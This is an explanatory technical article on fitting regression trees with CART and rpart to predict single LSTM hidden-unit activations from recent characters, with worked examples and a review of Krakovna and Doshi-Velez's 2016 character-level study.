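# Decision trees as probes for individual hidden units in recurrent networks

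## Recurrent networks, hidden units and regression trees

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences such as text, speech or heart-monitor readings. It processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so early items can affect what it computes much later. Each coordinate of that vector is a hidden unit, or unit, and its value at a given step is its activation. Training determines how each unit behaves, but nobody assigns it a meaning, and its activations are hard to interpret from the raw numbers.

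One way to learn what a hidden unit responds to is to fit a probe, a much simpler model that relates a trained network's activations to something a person can understand. In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) used decision trees as probes. They fitted a tree to predict a single unit's activation from the characters the network had just read, then inspected the tree.

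### Predicting the next character

Much of the early work on single recurrent units used networks that predict text one character at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) fix a vocabulary of K characters (87 for *War and Peace*, 101 for the Linux kernel source code) and represent each character as a vector x_t of K numbers, with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. The network computes a new hidden state h_t from x_t and the previous hidden state. A matrix then turns h_t into K scores, one for each possible next character, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

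Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the character that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on the right character gives a loss of 0.69 at that step, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The loss has no term for quotation marks, indentation or comments, so if a unit tracks one of them, either tracking it helped the prediction or it arose as a by-product.

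The task is useful for studying individual hidden units because a person can read the input. A text of a million characters gives a million activations for each unit, and the text that produced each activation is known.

The simplest recurrent network computes its hidden state like this:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)
```

Training sets the matrices W and U and the offset vector b, and the network uses the same values at every step. Since x_t contains a single 1, the product W x_t is one column of W, so each character adds a fixed positive or negative amount to each unit's total. The term U h_(t-1) adds a weighted sum of all the units' previous activations. The tanh function maps each coordinate of the total into the range from −1 to 1.

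Each hidden state depends on the current character and the previous hidden state, so in principle a unit's activation is a function of everything the network has read so far. Any short description of a unit has to leave out most of that history, and is accurate only if what it omits has little effect on the activation.

### The LSTM and its two vectors

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long stretches of text. Whatever they hold goes through U and tanh again at every step, and the training signal, on its way back through the same steps, tends to shrink to nothing or to blow up. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a separate internal memory, the cell state c_t, and three gates that control it:

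```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)        input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1) + b_g)     new content
c_t = f_t ∘ c_(t-1) + i_t ∘ g_t             cell state
h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)                       hidden state
```

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. At each step, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate sets how much of the new content enters the memory, and the output gate sets how much of the memory appears in h_t.

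An LSTM therefore keeps two vectors of the same length, and "unit number 7" could mean a coordinate of either. Karpathy and Johnson's pictures of text coloured by activation show tanh(c_t), the squashed cell state. *Building Interpretable Models* (Krakovna, 2016), the doctoral dissertation that contains the longer account of the tree method, instead uses "LSTM hidden states" for h_t. For the tree method, then, a hidden unit is a coordinate of h_t, and the matching coordinate of c_t is a memory cell.

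A hidden unit's activation can change while its memory cell stays the same. Suppose the cell holds the value 2, so that tanh(c_t) is 0.96. The hidden unit's activation is about 0.92 when the output gate is at 0.95, and about 0.05 when the gate is at 0.05. A tree fitted to the hidden unit therefore has to predict the gate as well as the memory. Karpathy and colleagues found no cell in their trained LSTMs that was consistently revealed to the hidden state or consistently blocked from it, so we can't assume that output gates are mostly open and ignore their effect. A cell that shows a clear pattern when coloured by tanh(c_t) may well have a hidden unit with a less clear pattern.

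Why look at single coordinates in the first place, when the network works with whole vectors? Part of the answer lies in the coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, expand the cell-state equation back through time and get

```
c_t = Σ_j w_(j,t) ∘ g_j,    where  w_(j,t) = i_j ∘ f_(j+1) ∘ … ∘ f_t
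```

Each memory cell is a weighted sum of the content from earlier steps, where the weight for step j is the input gate at that step times every forget gate since. The weights are vectors, so each coordinate has its own sum and its own rate of forgetting. A coordinate whose forget gate stays at 0.99 still holds 37% of a value after a hundred steps, while one at 0.9 holds less than 0.01%. Neighbouring coordinates can have quite different histories, so it is at least reasonable to examine each one separately.

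Levy and colleagues also tested how much of the LSTM's performance comes from this part. They trained cut-down versions on several language tasks, including word prediction on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Scores on that task are given as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Their medium-sized LSTM scored 83.9, and a version without the gates scored 140.9. Another version kept the gates but computed both the gates and the new content from the current word alone, with no mixing between coordinates from one step to the next. It scored 83.3, as good as the full model. These separately trained networks show that independent running sums are enough for the task, but an ordinary LSTM need not work that way. Its gates depend on the whole of h_(t-1), so every unit can influence every other at the next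 step.

A more general argument for examining individual units comes from the squashing functions. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a recurrent network without any. One can rotate its hidden state into a new set of axes and adjust the matrices to match without changing the predictions, so the original coordinates have no special standing. They point out that this does not work for other recurrent networks, because the effect of the nonlinearity depends on the choice of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a "privileged basis" and argues that they create an incentive for meaningful features to line up with single coordinates. The incentive does not guarantee this, and features often do not line up. A given unit may therefore have no tidy meaning, since a network may also use a distributed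 representation, with one property spread over many units.

### What a regression tree is

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to make a prediction, which in a regression tree is a number. Loh (2011), in *Classification and regression trees*, describes the standard regression tree, in which the questions divide the data into groups and the prediction for each group is the average target value of its examples.

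Take an invented unit in a network that reads computer code. A tree for it might look like this:

```
Is the current character a space?
  no  → −0.20
  yes → Is the character before it also a space?
          yes → 0.90
          no  → 0.65
```

The three numbers are at the tree's leaves. To predict the unit's activation at a given step, the tree starts at the top question (the root), follows the answers down and returns the number at the leaf it reaches. The value 0.90 is the unit's average activation over all the steps in the fitting data where both answers were yes. Each path from root to leaf is a rule whose conditions are joined by AND. For example, if the current character is a space AND the one before it is a space, the tree predicts 0.90. Someone familiar with code would guess that this unit responds to spaces, and most strongly to indentation.

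The feature set is the set of properties that the questions may refer to. In Krakovna's trees, these are the ten most recent characters, from x_t back to x_(t-9). This fixed stretch of recent input is called the window.

In a decision tree, the next question depends on the answers so far, as Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Classification and Regression Trees* (2008) explain. This property suits text particularly well. In the example, the previous character matters only if the current one is a space. A linear formula would have to add the same amount for a preceding space wherever it occurred, unless somebody had included the combination as a separate feature.

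This tree's predictions are crude because it can output only three values, while the unit's activation varies continuously. More leaves would fit better, but Loh notes that the larger a tree is, the harder it is to get any insight from it. This is a serious constraint for a probe, which is meant to help people understand the unit and can't do that if the tree is unreadable, even if it predicts well.

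### Scoring the fit

The usual score for a regression tree is R², the share of the unit's variance that the tree predicts:

```
R² = 1 − Σ(a_t − â_t)² / Σ(a_t − ā)²
```

Here a_t is the unit's activation at step t, â_t is the tree's prediction and ā is the unit's average activation. Both sums run over data not used to fit the tree. Suppose the invented unit has a variance of 0.20 on such data and the tree's mean squared error is 0.037. Then R² is 1 − 0.037/0.20, or about 0.82. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they always equal the average, and negative if they are worse than the average.

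Networks sometimes contain units whose activation never changes. For these units, the denominator of R² is zero, so R² has no finite value. According to its documentation, the *r2_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, returns 1.0 by default in this case if the predictions are perfect. A constant unit can therefore rank as the best-explained unit in the network.

Sometimes the question is only whether a unit is on or off, with "on" meaning above some threshold. The tree then predicts a yes or a no, and the customary score is F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the steps predicted "on" at which the unit really was on. Recall is the share of the steps at which the unit was on that the tree caught. F1 is their harmonic mean:

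```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the tree predicts "on" at 200 steps and is right at 180 of them, while the unit was on at 225 steps. Precision is 0.90, recall is 0.80 and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.85. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A rule that is right whenever it predicts "on" but finds only a tenth of the steps when the unit is on has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.55.

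### Which way the probe runs

The tree predicts one hidden unit's activation from many properties of the text. Most probes in the literature work in the opposite direction. Belinkov (2021) describes the usual method in *Probing Classifiers*. A researcher runs a trained model over some text, collects its internal vectors and trains a classifier to predict a property of the text from them, such as each word's part of speech. If the classifier does well, people conclude that the vectors contain information about the property.

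In neuroscience, a decoding model predicts properties of a stimulus from brain responses, and an encoding model predicts responses from properties of the stimulus (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies this distinction to artificial networks and identifies probes with decoding models. Its examples of encoding models include some that predict the response of particular retinal cells from an image. A tree fitted to one hidden unit closely resembles these models, but its input is characters instead of an image.

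If a unit and a property are statistically related, either a classifier that predicts the property from hidden units or a tree that predicts the unit from properties could detect the relation, but the two models differ in how much they have to account for. Suppose three hundred units are each very slightly higher inside quotation marks than outside. A classifier that sees all three hundred may detect quotations almost perfectly, which shows that the information is present somewhere in the hidden state. Trees fitted to those units one by one would correctly make little use of quotation marks, because quotation marks explain very little of what any one unit does. A good tree describes when its unit responds, but not where else in the network the same information might be.

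Large classifier weights do not reliably identify the individual units that encode a property. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate this with a decoder that uses two measured responses. One contains the signal plus some noise, and the other contains no signal but shares the noise. The best decoder gives the second response a substantial negative weight, because subtracting it cancels the noise. Anyone interpreting the weights directly would mistake the second response for a detector of the property.

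Decision trees can also serve as decoders. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) describes Feature-Guided Analysis, which grows trees that split on neuron values (such as whether neuron 31 in layer 1 is at or below 4.32) and whose leaves give the presence or absence of a feature, such as the digit 1 in an image. The rules look much like those of Krakovna's trees, but they are used to find which pattern of activations goes with a feature the researcher has already chosen.

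Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) make a related distinction in *DeepBase*, a system for testing such hypotheses in bulk. Their running example is a next-character LSTM with 500 hidden units that completes database queries. One can correlate each unit with a hypothesis such as "this character belongs to a keyword", or build a classifier on a group of units. They interpret success with a group as evidence that the units detect the keyword collectively, which can happen even if no individual unit is a keyword detector.

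Neither direction shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov makes this criticism of classifiers, and it applies equally to trees. A tree fitted to one unit can only describe it, by giving a short set of conditions on the input that predicts the unit's activations over a corpus.

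## How a tree is fitted to one unit

Fitting a tree to a hidden unit takes a trained network, a body of text and ordinary statistical software. The network's weights stay fixed. Krakovna used rpart, an R package. *Package {rpart}* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2026) says that it implements most of what is in a 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. The book's method, CART (classification and regression trees), needs no changes because a unit's activation is a number to predict, like any other numeric variable.

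### From text to table

The network reads the corpus one character at a time, and a script saves the unit's activation after each character. Every step becomes one row of a table, with the activation as the target and the characters in the window as the features. With a window of three characters instead of Krakovna's ten, an invented unit reading the code `f(a, b)` would give rows like these:

| Step | x_t | x_(t-1) | x_(t-2) | Activation |
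|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `,` | `a` | `(` | −0.22 |
| 5 | space | `,` | `a` | 0.81 |
| 6 | `b` | space | `,` | −0.17 |

The activation in row 5 is the one the network computes after reading the space. The network is predicting the `b` at that step, so it is easy to misalign the table by one place, which would make every rule in the tree off by one character. The first few steps of each document have no full window, so the script has to drop them or fill the gaps with a special "no character" value. The features are the same for every unit, so studying another unit only requires replacing the activation column and fitting the tree again.

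Some of the text has to be held out for scoring, and this should be whole documents rather than random rows, because rows from the same document are far from independent. Consecutive rows in the middle of a long indentation are almost identical, and a source file repeats its variable names throughout. If half of a file's rows are used for fitting and half for testing, a tree can score well by learning patterns specific to that file. If the corpus is one long text, such as a novel, whole chapters can be held out instead.

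How much text is enough depends on the unit and the features, but a study of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello gives a rough idea. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted trees to single neurons (a transformer's counterpart of hidden units) on sets of 60, 600, 6,000, 12,000 and 30,000 games, then counted the neurons that a tree predicted well on 500 other games. The count had nearly levelled off at 6,000 games, or roughly 360,000 board positions. A text of a few million characters has more rows than that, although a character can take many more values than a square on a board.

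### Choosing a question

CART starts with all the rows in one group and looks for the yes-or-no question that divides them best. For a regression tree, the best question is the one that brings the largest fall in the sum of squared errors, where a row's error is the distance between its activation and the average of its group. Therneau and Atkinson (2023), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, write the fall as the first line below. The rpart source code from The R Project computes it by the second line, which gives the same number and needs only the averages:

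```
fall = SS_T − (SS_L + SS_R)
     = n_L (m_L − m)² + n_R (m_R − m)²
```

SS_T is the sum of squared errors before the split, and SS_L and SS_R are the sums in the left and right groups after the split. The groups have n_L and n_R rows and average activations m_L and m_R, and m is the average activation before the split.

Suppose 20 of 100 positions in a text are spaces. The unit averages 0.8 on the spaces and −0.2 on the other 80 positions, so its overall average is 0. The squared errors around the two group averages add up to 4. Splitting on the question "is the current character a space?" therefore reduces the total squared error by 20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2² = 16, from 20 to 4. A tree with this single question has an R² of 16/20, or 0.80, on the fitting data.

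Another possible question is "does the current character follow a comma?" Suppose the answer is yes only at ten of the spaces, where the unit also averages 0.8. The remaining 90 positions average −8/90, or about −0.089, so this split removes 10 × 0.8² + 90 × 0.089² = 7.11, for an R² of 0.36. The unit is high at all ten positions after a comma, but the split leaves the ten other high positions grouped with the 80 low ones, so the tree splits on spaces instead.

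CART then repeats the search separately within each of the two groups. Splitting on commas no longer helps, because spaces average 0.8 whether or not they follow a comma, and none of the other characters follows one. So the finished tree has no comma split, even though "follows a comma" would have had an R² of 0.36 by itself. A feature can therefore be related to the unit even if it is absent from the tree.

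The rpart package gives some protection against this mistake, because by default it records the four next-best candidates at every split. In Therneau and Atkinson's example of predicting the prices of 105 cars, the top split is on engine displacement in cubic inches, with an R² of 0.460. Displacement in litres ties exactly, and horsepower reaches 0.455. Near-ties like these also make trees unstable, since slightly different data can change which split is chosen.

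CART chooses each question without considering which questions could follow it. If a unit responds only to a particular combination of two characters, a question about either one alone may reduce the error very little, and CART may choose a less relevant question instead. Therneau and Atkinson mention look-ahead rules as a possible remedy for some weaknesses of one-step splitting, but note that these rules require a great deal of computation.

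### Splitting on a hundred characters

rpart treats the character x_t as a categorical feature, so a split can send any set of characters to the left and the rest to the right. Separating spaces from all other characters is one such split. The parameter counts in Krakovna's dissertation imply that her Linux data contains 100 distinct characters. There are 2⁹⁹ − 1 ways to divide 100 characters into two groups, or about 6 × 10²⁹, so no program can try them all.

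To avoid trying every division of the characters into two groups, CART sorts the characters by the unit's average activation for each one and considers only the splits that cut the sorted list in one place. With 100 characters there are 99 such cuts. Wright and König (2019), in *Splitting on categorical predictors in random forests*, note that for regression this gives the same splits as trying every division. According to lecture slides from the course Introduction to Machine Learning, Fisher proved this for continuous targets in 1958.

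The best division is a single cut of the sorted list. Suppose a division produces a low group and a high group, with averages m_L and m_R. If a character in the low group has an average nearer to m_R, moving it to the high group reduces the squared error, and the same applies in reverse. In the best division, then, the midpoint between m_L and m_R separates the characters in the low group from those in the high group.

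The procedure finds the best split on the fitting data, but the resulting set of characters may be a strange one. Here is an invented unit over 1,000 positions, with the letters lumped together to keep the table short:

| Current character | Positions | Average activation | Fall in squared error if the cut comes just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| space | 150 | 0.60 | 64.3 |
| tab | 40 | 0.50 | 79.6 |
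| `~` | 2 | 0.35 | 79.9 |
| `Q` | 3 | 0.20 | 79.9 |
| `;` | 30 | 0.05 | 74.0 |
| other letters | 775 | −0.15 | – |

The best cut comes just below the tilde, by a margin too small to show at one decimal place. The tree therefore splits on whether the current character is a space, a tab or a tilde. Almost all of the improvement comes from the space and the tab. The tilde is included because the unit's activation happened to be fairly high both times one appeared, and with slightly different text the `Q` might have been included too.

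Many characters in real data are rare, like the tilde. If a unit's activations have a variance of 0.20 and the occurrences are independent, an average over 10,000 occurrences has a standard error of 0.004, while an average over five has a standard error of 0.20. Rare characters can therefore land almost anywhere in the sorted list, yet each must go to one side of the cut. The minimum leaf size doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the whole group and not to each character in it. Groups get smaller further down the tree, so more of their characters are rare. The problem is worse for questions about older characters in the window, because the unit's average may differ only slightly from one character to the next, and the cut can split the middle of the alphabet for no identifiable reason.

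In the caption to her example trees, Krakovna says she replaced "overly large and unintuitive splits" with dots. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez did the same with splits they judged uninformative. The dots make the pictures readable but hide part of the fitted model, so the printed tree can't reproduce the full tree's predictions.

The default plot labels in rpart can be misleading when the categories are characters. The package abbreviates categories to single letters, lower case first and then upper case, so a split labelled "a" refers to the first category in the list, which could be a newline, and not to the letter a. There are also only 52 such letters, too few for 100 characters. Printing the tree as text avoids these problems because the print function doesn't abbreviate names by default.

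Trees are also biased towards features with many categories. *Cross-Validated Variable Selection in Tree-Based Methods Improves Predictive Performance* (2015) points out that these features offer more distinct splits than numerical features or those with few categories. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (2021) attributes the bias to this difference, because a feature with more possible splits has more chances to reduce the error on the fitting data. The bias hardly matters among the ten characters of a window, as all ten have the same categories. It matters if somebody adds a yes-or-no feature such as "inside a comment", which has only one possible split, while each character has 99.

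The alternative is to give the tree a separate yes-or-no feature for every character in every place, such as "x_t is a space" and "x_(t-1) is a comma". Each question is easy to read, and no split can group a rare character with a common one. But the tree may need more questions. For a unit that responds to vowels, it needs five, while a tree that can split on sets of characters needs only one. Singh and colleagues gave their trees 320 features of this simple kind: three for each of the 64 squares (mine, yours or empty), one for each square the last move could have been on, and one for each square saying whether the last move flipped its piece.

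### When to stop, and what to cut back

Unless stopped, CART keeps splitting until each group is tiny. Therneau and Atkinson show the problem with a simulated digital display, in which seven unreliable lights carry information about the digit shown and 17 others flicker at random. They grew a large tree on 200 readings, and it classified about 85% of them correctly, but several of its splits used the random lights. After pruning, the tree had ten leaves and used only the informative lights. In a probe, a leftover split on a random feature would look like a finding about the unit.

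The pruning works by charging the tree for its size. For a tree T with sum of squared errors R(T), rpart uses the cost

```
R(T) + cp × (number of splits) × R(T_1)
```

where T_1 is the tree with no splits at all and cp is the complexity parameter. The pruned tree is the one with the lowest cost that can be made by removing branches from the large tree. As cp rises from zero, the branches come off one after another and leave a nested series of smaller trees.

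In a regression tree, each split must raise the overall R² by at least cp. The 2026 manual gives the default as 0.01. In the example with the spaces, R(T_1) is 20, so each further split would have to reduce the remaining error of 4 by at least 0.2. The other defaults are a minimum of 20 rows in a group before rpart tries to split it, a minimum of 7 rows in a leaf and a maximum depth of 30. These were sensible choices for data sets with a few hundred rows. With a million rows, the size limits rarely matter, and cp almost always determines when splitting stops.

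The default cp therefore affects what the tree can find. Suppose a unit has a variance of 0.20 and jumps by 1.0 whenever some pattern occurs, which is once in a thousand characters. A corpus of five million characters contains 5,000 examples of the pattern, enough to leave no statistical doubt about it. But the split that isolates it raises R² by only 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.20, or 0.005. This is below the default cp of 0.01, so the tree leaves it out. Therneau and Atkinson warn that 0.01 "sometimes over prunes, particularly for large data sets". A lower cp is better for finding rare patterns, though it produces a longer tree.

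The usual way to choose cp is cross-validation. The program divides the rows into ten groups, sets one aside, grows and prunes a tree on the other nine, and measures its error on the group it set aside. It does this for each group in turn and for each candidate value of cp. Therneau and Atkinson's car prices give the following results, with errors as a fraction of the error of a tree with no splits:

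| Splits | Error on fitting data | Cross-validated error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

R² is 1 minus the error. The tree with three splits has an R² of 0.69 on the data used to fit it and 0.47 under cross-validation, a gap that shows why the first figure shouldn't be reported alone. The tree with five splits has the lowest cross-validated error, but the errors in the last few rows are too close to separate. A common convention, the 1-SE rule, is to use the smallest tree whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. Here the limit is about 0.60, which gives the tree with three splits.

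The 1-SE rule will prune much less when the trees are fitted to hidden units. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so going from 105 cars to a million characters would cut them by a factor of about a hundred if the rows were independent. Almost any split that captures a real regularity, however slight, then survives pruning. Cross-validation still removes splits that fit noise, but it won't make the tree small enough for a person to understand, so a size limit has to be set by hand. Singh and colleagues capped their trees at depth 4, which allows at most 16 leaves, and required at least 100 rows for a split and 50 in a leaf. Another option is to prune every tree to the same number of leaves, as *Covariance-Driven Regression Trees* (2026) does when comparing CART with a rival method. Differences in R² between hidden units then can't come from differences in tree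 size.

Another default to change is rpart's random assignment of rows to the ten cross-validation groups (*R/rpart.R*), which brings back the problem of neighbouring rows and makes large trees look better than they are. To avoid this, the user can replace the number ten with a list of group numbers, one per row, giving all the rows of a document the same number. Therneau (2006) explained this on a mailing list, in *CV by rpart/mvpart*, and admitted that he had forgotten to document it. The 2026 manual still describes the setting only as the "number of cross-validations", though it mentions explicit groups under a related function.

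The held-out documents are used only after the tree is finished. The tree predicts a value for each of their rows, and the reported R² is calculated from these predictions. If a row contains a character that was absent from the fitting data, rpart stops at the first split it cannot apply and predicts the average of the group at that node.

### Predicting a value or predicting on and off

Some units seem to behave like switches, so it may be more natural to predict only whether they are on. Singh and colleagues fitted both kinds of tree. For the on/off version, they counted a unit as on when its activation was above a tenth of its highest value in the fitting data.

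This threshold would need care with an LSTM, whose hidden units have activations between −1 and 1. A unit that rests at 0.3 and rises to 0.9 inside quotation marks would always count as on, because its threshold would be 0.09. A unit that responds to a feature by dropping to −0.9 would count as off whenever it responded. It seems safer to look at a histogram of the activations first and place the threshold in a gap. If there is no gap, the unit probably doesn't have distinct on and off states, and a regression tree will describe it better.

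Choosing an on/off tree's splits by how many mistakes they remove works badly when the unit is usually off. Suppose the unit is on in 20% of the rows, and a split produces one group where it is on 46% of the time and another where it is never on. The split is informative, but the majority answer is "off" in both groups, so the number of mistakes doesn't change. Therneau and Atkinson use the same percentages to explain why rpart uses an impurity measure instead. The default is the Gini index, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group with a share p of "on" rows. This is twice the variance of the group's values when "on" is coded as one and "off" as zero, so the tree chooses the same splits as a regression tree fitted to those ones and zeros.

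Classification and regression trees differ in how they are pruned. In one of Therneau and Atkinson's medical examples, a split separates 40 patients, of whom 2 relapsed, from 21 patients, of whom 7 did. A classification tree predicts "no relapse" for both groups, so pruning removes the split. The split survives in a regression tree, which predicts 0.05 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. Therneau and Atkinson suggest that regression may be more sensible when the aim is to understand the data and not only to predict. A probe has that aim, so there is a good case for fitting a regression tree even to a unit that looks like a switch, with on coded as 1 and off as 0.

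Predicting the activation itself retains the most information. It distinguishes a unit that is at 0.65 on ordinary spaces from one that is at 0.90 there, and it needs no threshold. But squared error includes all variation, whether or not it matters. If a unit varies between −0.3 and −0.1 across most of the text, some of the tree's questions may only explain that variation, even if it is unimportant.

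### From leaves to a logical rule

In rpart, the function path.rpart returns the rule for any chosen leaf, and the add-on package rpart.plot can print a whole tree as a set of rules. Joining the rules of the leaves with high predictions by OR gives a single statement of when the unit is active. This statement is an OR of ANDs, called disjunctive normal form.

Turning a tree into a logical rule requires deciding which leaves are high. The leaves of an on/off tree are already labelled, but those of a regression tree need a threshold. Singh and colleagues used Otsu's threshold, which divides a set of numbers into two groups so that the variance within the groups is as small as possible. This is the CART criterion applied to activation values. The invented unit that responds most strongly to indentation has a tree with leaves at −0.20 (not a space), 0.65 (a space after a non-space) and 0.90 (a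 space after a space). If the leaves count equally, separating −0.20 from the other two leaves a sum of squared errors of 0.03, while separating 0.90 from the others leaves 0.36. The threshold therefore falls between −0.20 and 0.65, and two leaves are high. Joined by OR, their rules read "a space after a non-space, or a space after a space", which simplifies to "the current character is a space". This rule is short and correct, but it omits the stronger response to repeated spaces, so it is worth keeping the tree as well.

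Rules taken straight from a tree also tend to be clumsier than necessary, because their conditions follow the order of CART's splits. Singh and colleagues simplify them using the fact that each square on the board is either mine, theirs or empty. For example, "E2 is not theirs" and "E2 is not empty" together become "E2 is mine". If a path includes both "E2 is theirs" and "E2 is not empty", the second condition is redundant and can be dropped.

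The same simplification works for characters, since each place in the window holds exactly one. If a path first requires x_t to be a space, tab or newline, and later requires it to be a space, tab or semicolon, one condition requiring a space or tab can replace both. Repeated splits on the same place are common when the features have many categories, and taking the overlap sometimes removes the stray rare characters too. Merging conditions this way doesn't change which rows satisfy the rule, but deleting a stray character because it looks like an accident does, even if only for a few rows, so the edited rule needs a new F1 score on the held-out documents.

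Writing the trees in logical form also makes them searchable. Singh and colleagues can enter a condition such as "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" and retrieve the neurons whose rules it makes true. The same kind of search could list every unit in a text network that should be on at a space after a comma. The list would include the unit in the worked example, even though its tree contains no question about commas.

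## The 2016 study of character-level networks

Researchers had combined trees with neural networks for decades before 2016, but usually to imitate a whole network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) treats the network as a black box. Its program, TREPAN, generates new inputs, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a tree from the results. It can generate as many inputs as it needs, so it doesn't run short of examples deep in the tree. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree. Fidelity was between 86% and 96% on four tasks. On the heart disease diagnosis task, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and a tree grown directly from the patient data 71.0%.

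In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) similarly used intensive-care data to train gradient boosted trees to reproduce the outputs of an LSTM and other networks. Gradient boosted trees are a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. They show which patient measurements matter to the prediction, but they don't show what the network's individual units do.

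An older method, CRED, does fit trees to hidden units. Sato and Tsukimoto published it in 2001 for single-hidden-layer feed-forward networks, which have no memory of earlier inputs. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) describes its two stages. CRED first grows a tree that predicts the network's output from its hidden units, using questions such as "is h_2 above 0.5?" For each question, it then grows another tree that predicts the answer from the network's inputs. Substituting the rules from these trees into the rules from the first tree gives rules that predict the output from the inputs.

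DeepRED extends this to several hidden layers. In one test, the network computes whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. A tree fitted only to the network's inputs and outputs did no better than chance on new cases. DeepRED, which also uses the hidden units, reproduced the network perfectly after seeing 150 of the 256 possible inputs, because each hidden unit does only a small part of the calculation. However, substitution can greatly increase the number of rules. Across all five of their test problems, Zilke and colleagues had to abandon 65 of 141 runs, 54 for lack of memory and 11 for lack of time.

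Krakovna and Doshi-Velez avoid this problem because they don't try to reconstruct the output. They fit a tree to each unit's actual activation, whereas CRED predicts only whether the activation is above a threshold that matters to the output. Their networks are also recurrent, so a unit's activation may depend on characters much earlier in the text.

### Small LSTMs and a Markov model

The two authors presented the tree probe at a workshop in June 2016 and in a second workshop paper that November. Chapter 5 of Krakovna's dissertation, dated September, has the fullest account. The main subject of all three is whether a recurrent network becomes easier to interpret when it is combined with a hidden Markov model, and the trees are a fairly small part of the work.

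A hidden Markov model is a much simpler model of sequences. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of states, in this case 10 or 20. Each state has a list of probabilities for the character that appears and another for the state that comes next. Nothing earlier than the current state affects what follows. People generally consider such a model transparent, because they can look up which characters go with which state. (These states are categories, unlike the LSTM's hidden state.)

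In the main hybrid, Krakovna trains the Markov model first. It reads the text and gives a probability for each of its states at every step. The network's final layer then combines these probabilities, p_t, with the LSTM's hidden state to score each possible next character:

```
scores = A h_t + B p_t
```

Krakovna thought the LSTM would then only have to "fill in the gaps" in the Markov model's predictions, and so could be smaller. She also built a version that trains both parts together, but the decision trees come from the version that trains them one after the other and from standalone LSTMs.

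The LSTMs have one layer and 5 to 20 hidden units, and Krakovna trained them for ten passes over the data. She used 5 million characters of the Penn Treebank, 1 million of Shakespeare and 5 million of Linux kernel code. The Linux code has 100 distinct characters, and her parameter counts imply 50 in the Penn Treebank and 65 in Shakespeare. In the chapter, she also tests the hybrid on heartbeat recordings but reports no trees for them.

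Adding the Markov model helped the smallest networks most. On the Linux code, it reduced the loss of a 5-unit LSTM from 2.54 to 2.33 with 10 Markov states, but reduced the loss of a 20-unit LSTM only from 1.88 to 1.87. The hybrids also have more parameters than plain LSTMs with the same number of hidden units. A hybrid with 10 hidden units and 20 Markov states has 4,830 parameters and a loss of 2.07, while a plain LSTM with 15 units has 4,845 and a loss of 2.03. Krakovna acknowledges that the two perform about equally well with similar numbers of parameters, but argues that the hybrid's extra parameters are easier to interpret than the weights inside an LSTM.

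These networks have only ten units, so a person using the tree probe can examine every one. But those ten units have to hold everything the LSTM contributes to predicting the next character, so each is probably more likely to combine several properties than a unit in a network with hundreds.

### What the units track

Many of the units combined properties. Krakovna describes them as distributed representations "involving several kinds of features at once, such as vowels and numbers". Other units responded to narrower features, such as spaces in the Penn Treebank or comment symbols in the Linux code.

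According to the captions of Krakovna's example trees, the units of the ten-unit hybrid "mostly track spaces and numbers" on the Penn Treebank and "mostly track comment characters" on Linux. This is hard to reconcile with the remark that many units mix several kinds of features. Perhaps the first splits in most of the Linux trees concern comment characters and the later ones concern other things. Both descriptions could then be fair, depending on how much each split contributes to the prediction, which Krakovna doesn't report.

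The November paper interprets the Linux trees differently. Most of the ten units track comment characters, and Krakovna and Doshi-Velez take this as a sign that the network has a distributed representation of them. They use the term for one property spread over several units, while the dissertation uses it for one unit that responds to several properties, and both can be true of the same network.

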